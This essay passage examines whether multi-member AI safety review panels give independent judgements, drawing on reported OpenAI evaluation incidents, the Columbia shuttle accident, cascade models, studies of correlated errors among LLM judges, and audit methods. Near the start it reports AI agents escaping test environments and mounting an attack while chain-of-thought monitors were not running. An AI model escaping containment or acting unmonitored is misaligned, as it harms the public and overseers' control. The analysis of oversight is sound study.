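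OpenAI has not publicly named the people behind either decision. "Responders" could mean one engineer on duty or a team whose members each looked at the evidence. It is also unclear whether the people who allowed the evaluations to resume on 7 July knew about the advice of 27 June and, if they did, whether they reconsidered it or treated it as settled. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether several people each made a judgement on these decisions, or whether anyone senior reviewed them.

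Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. The agents' earlier behaviour supports this, and an OpenAI employee acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That judgement may partly be hindsight, though. The people who advised on 27 June might have answered a narrow question, such as whether the activity was damaging a particular server, without judging whether the whole test was safe. They also lacked important evidence. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out, did not run on these evaluations. A second reviewer with the same incomplete information could easily have given the same advice.

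OpenAI's safety rules may not have required anyone more senior to decide, since continuing a test does not fit neatly into the Preparedness Framework's procedures for releases and internal use. OpenAI has also not published which decisions its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the right to approve. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had any part in these decisions, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes.

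The SSC is now overseeing OpenAI's investigation of the attack. If its members knew about the earlier incidents and let the testing continue, they are partly reviewing their own conduct. If they didn't know, investigators should find out why nobody told them. OpenAI could settle which is true by publishing what the committee learned and when.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or oversight. No court has yet ruled on the claim. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and faster intervention when models misbehave. Faster intervention depends partly on who has the authority to stop a test and whether that person must wait for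 others to agree.

### *Columbia* and the managers who trusted one engineer

No published case includes records from an AI company showing that a review panel relied on one member's judgment. In the episodes at OpenAI, people instead allegedly skipped a review or misdescribed its result, or the reviewers remain unknown. Panels that rely on one member may still be common. Every signature is genuine, so a whistleblower has no missing approval to point to, and companies rarely publish the emails and minutes that could reveal the problem.

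Investigators did obtain such records after NASA lost the space shuttle *Columbia*. About 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. In the first volume of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reconstructed how NASA had judged the damage during the flight.

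The Mission Management Team, a group of senior managers led by Linda Ham, was responsible for that judgement. They concluded that the foam strike did not endanger the flight and would at worst mean extra repairs after landing. Someone who knew only the conclusion and the list of attendees would have thought that a large group had weighed the danger with help from its engineers.

The managers drew much of their confidence from Calvin Schomburg, an engineer at NASA's Johnson Space Center whom they regarded as an expert on the shuttle's heat protection. On 21 January he wrote in an email that the strike should not be a problem. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, was only starting its formal analysis that day and did not present its results until 24 January, so the managers had Schomburg's opinion before they had the analysis.

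Schomburg was an expert on the tiles that covered much of the shuttle, but not on reinforced carbon-carbon, the material that protected the front edge of the wings. Early analysis suggested that the foam might have hit that edge. The Board found that neither Schomburg nor the managers had carefully distinguished the two materials, so nobody asked whether his reassurance applied to both.

Other engineers wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit to get better evidence. The Board identified three separate requests for such pictures during the flight, none of which succeeded. Ham asked who needed the images, found no one who claimed a firm requirement for them, and ended the effort. In effect, the engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures that might show it.

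Without photographs, the Debris Assessment Team relied partly on Crater, a mathematical model that predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the tiles. Engineers had calibrated it on pieces hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit *Columbia*. The team concluded that the shuttle could return safely, but its analysis contained large uncertainties. The managers heard the results on 24 January in a short oral summary from another engineering manager, Don McCormack, which left out most of those uncertainties.

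Some participants at that meeting were listening by telephone and missed part of the discussion. Ham told them that Schomburg did not expect heat to burn through the shuttle's structure, and that the damage could therefore be repaired after landing. She asked for questions and the meeting moved on. The people on the telephone had heard one engineer's opinion, repeated by the chair, who already agreed with it.

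The Board learned of this exchange from a transcript of the meeting. It established the order of events from emails, which showed that Schomburg had offered his view before the formal analysis was finished. Interviews helped it work out why the requests for photographs had failed. A signed decision would have contained almost none of this. The Board could also compare what the engineers had written with what the managers had heard, and see how much of the engineers' doubt had not reached the managers.

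In later tests, investigators fired a piece of foam at a section of wing edge and made a hole about 16 inches across. They also asked NASA to study whether it could have saved the crew if it had discovered the damage early, and NASA judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but possible. During the flight, Ham had treated the foam as unimportant partly because she thought little could be done about it, an assumption nobody had tested.

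*Columbia* is the best candidate for a group decision that rested on one person, but the decision had other support too. The Debris Assessment Team made a separate judgement and also concluded that the shuttle could land safely. The managers had seen foam hit earlier shuttles without disaster and had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The Board put much of the blame on NASA's culture and schedule pressure. The managers might have reached the same decision if Schomburg had never written to anyone, though they would have had less reason to feel sure of it while the engineers were still asking for photographs.

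## How much does each extra reviewer add?

Much of the *Columbia* flight managers' confidence in their decision came from one man, though they thought a group of engineers supported it. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers can illustrate how much protection a panel loses when it relies so heavily on one person.

### Five reviewers who can each block a release

Suppose five people review a model that has a serious flaw, and the company releases it only if all five approve. Each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing the flaw. If they judge separately, and one person's miss doesn't make the others more likely to miss it, a single reviewer would let through 30% of such flaws, two would let through 9%, and five would let through 0.24% (0.3⁵), or about one in 400.

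Now suppose that the other four never read the report and approve whenever the first reviewer does. The panel then misses the flaw 30% of the time, as often as she does alone. If the four follow her half the time and read for themselves otherwise, the miss rate is the average of 30% and 0.24%, about 15%. Two reviewers who always read for themselves would do better, missing the flaw 9% of the time.

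Even occasional deference makes a panel miss many more flaws. If the other four reviewers follow the lead reviewer in only one case in ten, the panel misses 3.2% of flaws, thirteen times as many as a panel that never defers.

These figures assume that all four reviewers take the shortcut in the same cases, perhaps because a launch is close and everyone is busy. If each reviewer instead has an independent 50% chance of taking it, the panel misses only 5.4%, because at least one of them reads the report in 15 cases out of 16.

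| How the other four work | Chance that all five miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| Always judge separately | 0.24% |
| All follow the lead in the same tenth of cases | 3.2% |
| Each follows in half of cases, at different times | 5.4% |
| All follow in the same half of cases | 15% |
| Always follow | 30% |

The calculation also assumes that the flaw is visible in the material, that anyone who notices it objects, and that the objection stops the release. The first assumption fails if the evaluators never ran the test needed to reveal the flaw.

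It also treats all flaws as equally hard to find. Suppose instead that a quarter of flaws are subtle, and that each reviewer misses 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but about 15% of flaws would get past all five even if they worked separately, as many as with the panel that defers in half of all cases. The extra four reviewers may therefore add little, even if the company forbids them to confer, when all five have the same training and find the same things difficult.

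### Reviewers who give scores

Some reviews ask each member to score the remaining risk, say from 1 to 10, and then average the scores. For averages, statisticians have a standard way to count how many independent reviewers a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one reviewer's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from the variance of the average score, which measures how far chance errors push that average from the true value. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance of a single score by n. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the number of independent reviewers whose average score would have the same variance.

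Five reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent reviewers. Adding more people like them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, which is 1.67 in this case. Five reviewers with a correlation of only 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones.

The formula does not apply when any one reviewer can block a decision. It uses the correlation between pairs of reviewers' misses, but a flaw gets through such a panel only if every reviewer misses it. The panel whose members all defer in the same half of cases can be compared with a hypothetical panel whose members never defer. Members of the second panel all catch the same 54% of flaws, and each independently misses 65% of the rest. On both panels, each reviewer misses 30% of flaws, the correlation is 0.5 and the effective number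 is 1.7. Yet the first panel lets through 15% of flaws and the second 5.4%.

### Why a careful reviewer may ignore her own doubts

Reviewers can stop using their own judgement without being lazy or afraid. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Restaurant A starts with a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A.

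The second person has a tip for B, which cancels out the first person's tip, so she goes by the general odds, which favor A, and also picks A. She would have picked A whichever tip she had, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. Everyone ends up in A, although their combined tips are overwhelming evidence for B.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called this an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). It starts when a person's best choice, given what she has seen others do, no longer depends on her own information.

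Their simplest example applies to a panel whose members vote in turn. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that each reviewer's reading of the report points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first reviewer's reading is favourable, so she approves. If the second reviewer's reading is unfavourable, it cancels out the first and he tosses a coin. The third reviewer sees two approvals, but her own reading is unfavourable. She can infer that the first reading was favourable and that the second probably was. Given all three readings, the model is still 57% likely to be safe, so she approves. She would have approved whatever her reading, so the fourth and fifth reviewers learn nothing from her vote and approve as well, regardless of their own readings.

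Bikhchandani and colleagues also worked out how often a cascade settles on the wrong answer. If p is the accuracy of each person's information, the chance in a long enough queue is (2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. With 70% accuracy it is 25%, little better than the 30% error rate of one reviewer. If five such reviewers voted in secret, the majority would be wrong 16% of the time.

The model assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which may not be true for AI releases. A 43% chance that an AI model is unsafe would be a very good reason to object, even for someone who thinks it is probably safe. A reviewer who takes this view should speak up where the third reviewer in the example stays quiet. She may still find it hard to object if she believes that nearly all AI models are safe. If she starts out 95% sure that one is safe, a single unfavourable reading lowers that only to 89%.

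The model also assumes that reviewers see each other's decisions but not the reasons for them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared this with a group whose members can see everyone's evidence. In that group, everyone learns of a doubt even if the person who has it goes along with the others, and enough doubts eventually lead the group to reverse an early mistake. Members of a release panel can usually talk, so they can avoid a cascade if the third reviewer mentions what worried her. Banerjee suggests stopping the first few people from seeing one another's choices, which everyone may agree to before they know their place in the queue.

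There is some evidence that people behave this way in practice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, cites experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices over their own information. It also cites a study of patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. Cascades are fragile, according to the survey, because the people in one are often close to undecided and a little new information can change their minds. The members of a unanimous panel may therefore be much less sure than their agreement suggests.

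### The case for following an expert

Weak reviewers can add a lot of protection if they judge independently, even when one reviewer is so much better that deferring to her can make sense. Suppose the lead reviewer misses only 5% of serious flaws and each of the other four misses 50%. If the four always follow her, the panel misses 5%. If all five judge independently and any of them can block, it misses 0.3%.

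The four extra reviewers also raise false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, 34% of safe models will draw an objection from at least one of them. If 10 models in every 100 have a serious flaw, separate review would then hold up about 66 safe models for each dangerous release it prevented, not counting the lead reviewer's false alarms.

Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what an objection leads to. If it means another week of testing, 66 delays may be acceptable to stop one dangerous release. If it means cancelling the product, the company will soon start to overrule its reviewers or look for more agreeable ones. One compromise is to let the lead block a release alone but require objections from at least two of the other four. With the same numbers, the panel would miss 1.6% of flaws, and the four would hold up only 5% of safe models.

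Deferring to the expert looks best when the alternative is a majority vote. If stopping a release took objections from three of the five reviewers, this panel would miss 33% of serious flaws, because the four weaker reviewers could outvote the expert. A company considering majority voting might do better to trust its best reviewer, but under a blocking rule it loses real protection if the others follow her.

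The argument also holds only if the company knows who its best reviewer is and what she is best at. The *Columbia* managers deferred to an expert on tiles about damage that may not have involved tiles. Serious flaws in AI models seldom come to light in a way that lets anyone score the people who approved the models, so a company may have little basis for believing that its lead misses only 5%.

### What second checks achieved in a hospital

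Nobody has published miss rates for AI release panels, but researchers have measured second checks in medicine. In the children's hospital that Westbrook and colleagues studied, only 1% of the required double-checks were independent, and errors did not fall significantly. Observers recorded each check in real time. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the medical records to find errors.

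The result also sets a rough limit on how much the required checks could have helped. If they had stopped half of all errors, the odds ratio would have been 0.5 or lower, but the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21. Second nurses who looked for themselves and caught most mistakes would probably have produced a larger effect. Deference could explain why the effect wasn't larger, but so could errors that happened after the check or that the second nurse couldn't see. The comparison group was also small (231 doses with an incomplete check or none), and those doses may have differed in other ways.

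The potential harm from errors did not fall significantly either. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, so the 3,296 primed checks used roughly 350 hours. Where double-checking was optional, nurses chose to do it for 26% of doses, and those doses had fewer and less serious errors.

Other studies do not settle how well double-checking works. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did it. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers often count a documented second check as completed without asking whether it was independent. They also say that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, which would lead them to defer even where the rules require two separate checks.

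### AI systems as extra reviewers

Developers already use language models to grade the output of other models, and a company could add several to a review panel at little cost. They would help most if they made different mistakes, but research from 2025 and 2026 has found that they share many of their mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set, of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

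Shared errors also make a model a lenient judge of similar models, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond the chance overlap expected from their accuracy. They then had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% to the Qwen model's 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test.

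Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They worry that as errors become harder for humans to find, people will rely more on AI oversight, even though the AI reviewers are increasingly likely to overlook the same things. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and they do not claim to have shown what causes the similarity.

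Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. By the formula for averaged scores, the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

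Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would have been worth between four and six independent ones. That comparison is probably biased in the humans' favor, because their own majority defined the right answer.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. A panel of ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each, was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding the five small models, with one prompt each, to six leading models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because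 the weaker models made different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

Studies disagree about whether a panel of models beats its best member. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or outperformed the panel. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best three-model panel beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 judges outperformed each of its members, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with AI-written software in which a majority vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. Correlated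 reviewers can evidently still help, though less than the same number of independent reviewers would.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, models from different families shared fewer errors than models from the same family, but Kohli found only a small difference. In the fact-checking system described in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than one from the same family. Replacing that judge with a second stage improved accuracy by 10 points where their errors differed most and by 3 points where their errors were most alike, though the experiment covered only six arrangements. A company that wants independent AI reviewers would have to measure their errors on cases with known answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, and repeat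 the measurement whenever it changes a model.

Most of these experiments used majority votes, which work differently from a panel where any member can block a decision. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If models reviewing a safety report behaved similarly, one of them would usually notice a problem that most of the others had missed. However, nobody would know in advance which model to believe, and fifteen models with a veto would raise many false alarms. A company could instead treat each AI objection as a reason for a person to reread the relevant pages, so that a false alarm would take up little time.

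## How can an auditor tell from the records who really reviewed?

A signature on a review form doesn't prove that the signer studied the evidence. Auditors of company accounts have long had to determine whether managers who approve figures actually reviewed them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates these auditors. Its Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), warns that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works.

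PCAOB staff issued the alert because auditors often did too little testing of companies' internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in the accounts. In 46 of the 309 audits covered by the PCAOB's 2010 inspections (15%), the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on these controls. Inspectors frequently cited weak testing of managers' reviews, among other failures. The PCAOB saw some improvement in its 2018 inspections, according to Compliance Week's *All Management Review Controls articles*.

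The binding standard, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, ranks four ways of testing a control, from weakest to strongest: asking people about it, watching them do it, inspecting documents, and repeating the check. Asking alone is not enough. The alert gives the example of an imaginary company with four branches. Each month, every branch's financial controller compares expenses with the forecast and the previous year, investigates large differences, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. To test this review, the auditor repeats some of the controllers' analyses to see whether they turn up the same problems. The auditor also inspects what the chief financial officer was shown, and attends some of the meetings between the officer and the controllers or reads summaries of them.

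In a safety review, the auditor would read the evaluation report himself, list the results that a competent reviewer should have questioned, and look for signs that each reviewer noticed them. This is slow, and he would need help from experts in subjects such as virology. But under the PCAOB alert, a financial auditor can't skip testing a control by assuming that it works because he found no errors in the accounts. The PCAOB's rules cover only financial reporting, so AI companies can borrow the methods but don't have to.

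### An invented log

A review record is everything a review leaves behind, including access logs, comments, drafts, minutes and signatures. In an invented example, a five-member panel must decide whether to approve a release based on a 180-page report. The lead reviewer reads the report over two days and writes a two-page summary that recommends release. She sends the summary to the others at 16:00 on the second day and signs at 16:02.

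| Reviewer | Time in full report | Opened summary | Comments | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 6 hours | Wrote it | 14 | 16:02 |
| Head of security | Never opened | 16:03 | 0 | 16:05 |
| Head of product | Never opened | 16:04 | 0 | 16:06 |
| General counsel | Never opened | 16:05 | 0 | 16:08 |
| Outside biologist | Never opened | 16:08 | 1 | 16:11 |

The biologist's only comment is that the model's 12% success rate on a virology test is acceptable. That figure is a typo in the lead's summary. The rate in the full report is 21%.

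### What the reviewers opened

The auditor can start by checking whether each reviewer opened the evidence before signing. This requires access logs from the system that holds the report and, if possible, from the one that holds the test transcripts. In this case, only the lead opened the report. If the head of security had opened it the next morning, he might have learned something useful, but he would already have signed.

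People often open a file and then do something else, so an entry in an access log is weak evidence that they read it. A missing entry is stronger evidence that they didn't, provided the log is complete. PCAOB staff found that some audit firms had relied on computer-generated reports without testing the systems or queries that produced them. An auditor of safety reviews can avoid this mistake by opening, downloading and printing the report under review, then checking which of these actions appear in the log. If downloads don't appear, a missing entry is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have read a downloaded copy.

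The time a reviewer spent is most useful for ruling out that they read the whole report. The lead took two minutes a page, a believable pace for a technical report. Her colleagues all signed within nine minutes of her signature. Even a colleague who used all nine minutes would have had to read a page every three seconds to finish the 180 pages. Each of them took two or three minutes, which was enough to read the summary.

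A long reading time doesn't prove that a reviewer examined the work closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked people's eyes as they reviewed short computer programs, some with labels marking parts of the code as AI-generated. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinize it more.

The auditor should also find out whether everyone relied on the same summary. He needs the message that asked for approvals, its attachments and the drafts of the summary. He can then compare the summary with the full report and list the results the lead left out. The other four could not have weighed those results unless they learned of them elsewhere. The *Columbia* investigators similarly compared the engineers' analysis with what the managers had heard.

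### What the reviewers wrote and changed

Specific comments are better evidence than reading time. If the general counsel had asked why the evaluators stopped one test after 50 attempts, and that number appeared only on page 97, he would probably have read page 97 or talked to someone who had. A reviewer could write "Looks good" after reading every page or none. The auditor therefore needs the full comment history and any reasons reviewers gave for their decisions.

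An auditor can also compare each reviewer's wording with the lead's memo. Shared phrases may come from a company template or standard technical terms, but shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying. In the invented record, the biologist almost certainly took the 12% figure from the summary. Someone could read the whole report and still copy the wrong number, but a reviewer who had studied the virology results would probably have noticed the error.

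Software engineers have studied approvals without comments. In code review, a programmer proposes a change and colleagues approve it, often with the phrase "looks good to me". Doğan and Tüzün (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, asked 32 experienced developers about bad reviewing habits and then searched 226,292 reviews from eight open-source projects for those habits. All 32 agreed that careless approval, as the researchers described it, is a bad habit. But the researchers left it out of their automated search because many developers doubted that anyone could detect it accurately. One said he sometimes approves code immediately because he finds nothing wrong with it.

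Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, tried a simpler signal, whether reviewers had left any comments. In five large projects, 64.7% of proposed changes had reviews without comments. When the researchers examined reviews by hand, they judged superficial reviewing to be 3.5 times as common in reviews without comments as in reviews with them.

A review without comments is therefore a warning sign, but that ratio doesn't show how often such a review is superficial. If 20% of reviews with comments were superficial, 70% of those without comments would be. If only 4% of reviews with comments were superficial, the figure for those without would be 14%, and most reviewers who left no comments would have done their job. Gön and colleagues also found no significant difference between changes reviewed with and without comments in how often developers later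 reopened the underlying issues.

An inspector who reads the work along with the comments can judge a review more directly. In *Anti-patterns in Modern Code Review*, Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues took 100 reviews from OpenStack, an open-source cloud-computing project, and had three people separately inspect each one for a given fault. They classed 14 reviews as shallow, meaning that the comments were only about style or that a complex change drew no detailed comments. The inspectors' agreement on this label was high, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed perfectly on whether too few people had taken part, and the researchers thought agreement on shallowness was lower because it is partly subjective.

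Inspectors could all agree about what a reviewer did and still be wrong, because a programmer who studies a change for an hour and finds only a badly named variable leaves the same comment as one who glanced at it. Each inspection took 5 to 25 minutes. A 180-page safety report would take far longer, so an auditor could probably inspect only a sample of reviews.

The best evidence that a reviewer contributed is a change the auditor can trace to that person. The auditor can look for such changes in successive drafts, requests for more tests, and conditions the panel attached to the release. In the invented record, the lead made all 14 substantive comments, so any improvement to the report probably came from her. If the evaluators had rerun a test because the head of security called them about it, the auditor could credit him with a judgement on that test even though he left no comments. A good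 report may need no changes, so a reviewer who changes nothing in one review is less worrying than one who changes nothing in twenty.

The auditor should also look for changes made after the reviewers signed. Gön and colleagues found that programmers made more of these late changes when the review contained no comments. If five people approve a draft and the product team then weakens a safeguard, nobody has reviewed the version the company releases.

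### Who signed first, and what happened without the lead

Timestamps from the signing system show the order and spacing of signatures. All four colleagues signed after the lead and within nine minutes of her. They may have been waiting for her verdict, but they may also have signed after a two-hour meeting in which they argued over the results, or the software may not prompt the others to sign until the lead has. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor needs the panel's calendar, the signing software's settings and the timestamps from earlier reviews.

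A longer history can also show whether the same people keep approving one another's work. In four of the projects that Doğan and Tüzün studied, 150 of 492 regular contributors (30%) had a "review buddy", a colleague who reviewed at least half of their changes. In the other four projects, only 3 of 59 did. Programmers may choose a buddy out of convenience, but sometimes only one colleague understands the code they are changing.

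The auditor can learn the most from occasions when the lead was away. Suppose she misses three reviews in a year. If the others open the full reports and question the evaluators then, they can review but probably rely on her when she is there. If they postpone every decision until she returns, the company depends on her more than its rules suggest. If they sign in nine minutes without her, nobody may have reviewed those models.

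To compare reviews done with and without the lead, the auditor needs leave records and the logs of several reviews. He should check that the reviews were of similar difficulty, since a company may save important decisions for when the lead is available. He should also check whether a deputy took her place, since the other reviewers may have followed the deputy instead.

### What the auditor may conclude

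From the invented record, the auditor can report that the lead studied the evaluation report and that the system contains no sign of anyone else opening it. The other four signed within nine minutes of her, and one of them repeated her typing error. The auditor may conclude that the company has not shown that more than one person examined the evidence, but not yet that the other four deferred to her, and certainly not that they acted in bad faith.

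This is still a serious finding if the company has told the public that five people reviewed the model. Under *AS 2201*, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is. Under the same approach, the company would have to support its claim of five reviews. If the company refused to hand over its logs, the auditor could follow the standard's rule for restricted audits and either decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

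The auditor has to interview the reviewers before going further, because such a log can have several innocent explanations. Some would mean that the panel made more than one independent judgement. Others would show that the reviewers weren't careless, but that the company still had only one independent judgement.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | What it would mean for independence |
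|---|---|---|
| The lead briefed the others orally | Calendar entry, slides, list of attendees | They knew more than the summary contained, but heard her view before forming their own |
| The evaluators briefed them directly | Calendar entry, slides, notes of questions | They had information that the lead had not selected |
| They had worked on the tests earlier | Comments on test plans or early drafts | They knew the evidence, but may have been judging their own work |
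| They read the report offline | Download or printing records, annotated copies | Each may have made a full, separate review |
| They had divided the work | A list of assignments dated before the review | Each part had one reviewer |

The auditor should interview the reviewers separately and ask open questions before showing them the log. He can ask what each person read, which result worried them most, when they decided and what would have led them to refuse. Someone who read a printed copy on a train should be able to describe a difficult result that isn't in the summary. He can then ask about details, for example where the biologist got the 12%. He should also ask the evaluators which panel members contacted them, since the evaluators have less reason to defend the panel.

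Memory is unreliable, and people who signed a form have an interest in saying they read what came with it, so the auditor should look for a record that supports each explanation. The PCAOB accepts that some controls leave no documents, and suggests that auditors of smaller companies combine interviews with other methods, such as observation or repeating the check. If the reviewers say they always discuss the evidence in person, the auditor can attend the next meeting.

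### Searching many approvals for breaches

An auditor can check hundreds of approvals by computer using process mining, which reconstructs how work moved through an organisation from event logs. These logs list each step with its time and usually the person who did it. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014), in *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, applied process mining to purchasing records from a leading global bank. They found payments without approval and breaches of segregation of duties, the rule that different people must carry out certain steps. The bank's internal auditors had missed these cases when they examined the same data with conventional methods.

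Chiu and Jans (2019), in *Process Mining of event logs*, examined the whole event log of a large European bank instead of a sample. They searched for unusual sequences of steps, employees who broke segregation of duties, people involved in several possible breaches, and odd timing such as work at weekends. An auditor could search an AI company's records the same way for releases without a required approval, evaluators who approved their own reports, and signatures that came before the final test results.

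These searches find missing or duplicate approvers more easily than those who deferred to others. *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) includes a query for separation of duties, which finds pairs of steps that different people performed. The invented panel would pass such a test because five different people signed. To detect deference, the company would have to add document access to its event log, and the auditor would have to search for people who signed without opening the full report.

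A broader search also produces more false alarms. Jans and Hosseinpour (2019), in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, warn that too many can leave an internal audit department unable to function. To reduce false alarms in fraud detection, Baader and Krcmar combined warning signs with a reconstruction of the process around each suspicious transaction, so an investigator can see the context.

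It can also help to have an expert check what a search of the records finds. In *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024), researchers searched a software company's sales records for departures from good practice. A specialist in the process confirmed that all the example violations they discussed reflected poor discipline. The researchers had selected the rules that produced those examples, so this result doesn't give an error rate for searches in general.

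An auditor can raise false alarms by ignoring an organisation's own rules. Doğan and Tüzün found that 60% of changes in LibreOffice, a free office suite, had no reviewer other than the author, compared with 4% in Qt, a set of tools for building software. LibreOffice allows its core developers to approve their own changes, but Qt forbids this. The lack of a second reader may be equally risky in both projects, but an auditor who counted every case as a breach would be wrong about many of the LibreOffice changes.

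Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 sign-offs came from people who merely followed the lead, and the other 80 were genuine. A log test flags 18 of the 20 but also 16 of the 80, so almost half of the 34 flags (47%) are false alarms. The auditor then checks the flagged sign-offs through interviews and further records, which correctly clear 12 of the 16 genuine reviewers but wrongly clear 2 of the 18 followers. Of the 20 sign-offs still flagged, 16 (80%) are correct. The extra checks raise the number of missed followers from two to four, but they keep the auditor from wrongly accusing 12 genuine reviewers.

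Running more tests on the same log may help less than it seems to. A reviewer who printed the report and wrote her notes on paper will appear in the log never to have opened it, spent time on it or commented on it. The auditor would see three warning signs with the same harmless cause. An interview or a record from a different system is more useful than a fourth test on the log.

### Reviewers who know what the auditor counts

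Once reviewers know that an auditor counts minutes and comments, they can raise both counts without reading more carefully, by leaving the report open during lunch or asking a language model for ten plausible comments. If a company spaces its signatures a day apart, its records will no longer show five in nine minutes, but four of the reviewers may still be approving because the first one did.

One developer whom Doğan and Tüzün surveyed said his company considers careless approvals when it decides on promotions, and expects reviewers to approve a change only if they would be comfortable taking ownership of it. This may well make reviewers read more carefully, but it also gives them a reason to leave comments that make them look careful.

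Automatic records are harder to embellish than documents that reviewers write about their own work. In *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi argue that event logs are valuable to auditors because computers record them independently of the person being audited. The auditor should get these logs directly from the people who run the systems and ask whether anyone on the release team can edit them. Written files are more vulnerable to tampering, and Whitehouse (2016) reported that the PCAOB had warned audit firms against improperly altering their documentation in connection with its inspections.

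*AS 2201* tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. In a safety review, the auditor might examine comments one year and the history of drafts the next. The auditor can also compare reviews from before and after the company announced any monitoring. If comments tripled after the announcement but reviewers requested no more tests or changes than before, the extra comments were probably written to impress the auditor. Changes to the tests or safeguards are harder to fake than comments, because someone has to make them and can explain why.

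### What outsiders can see

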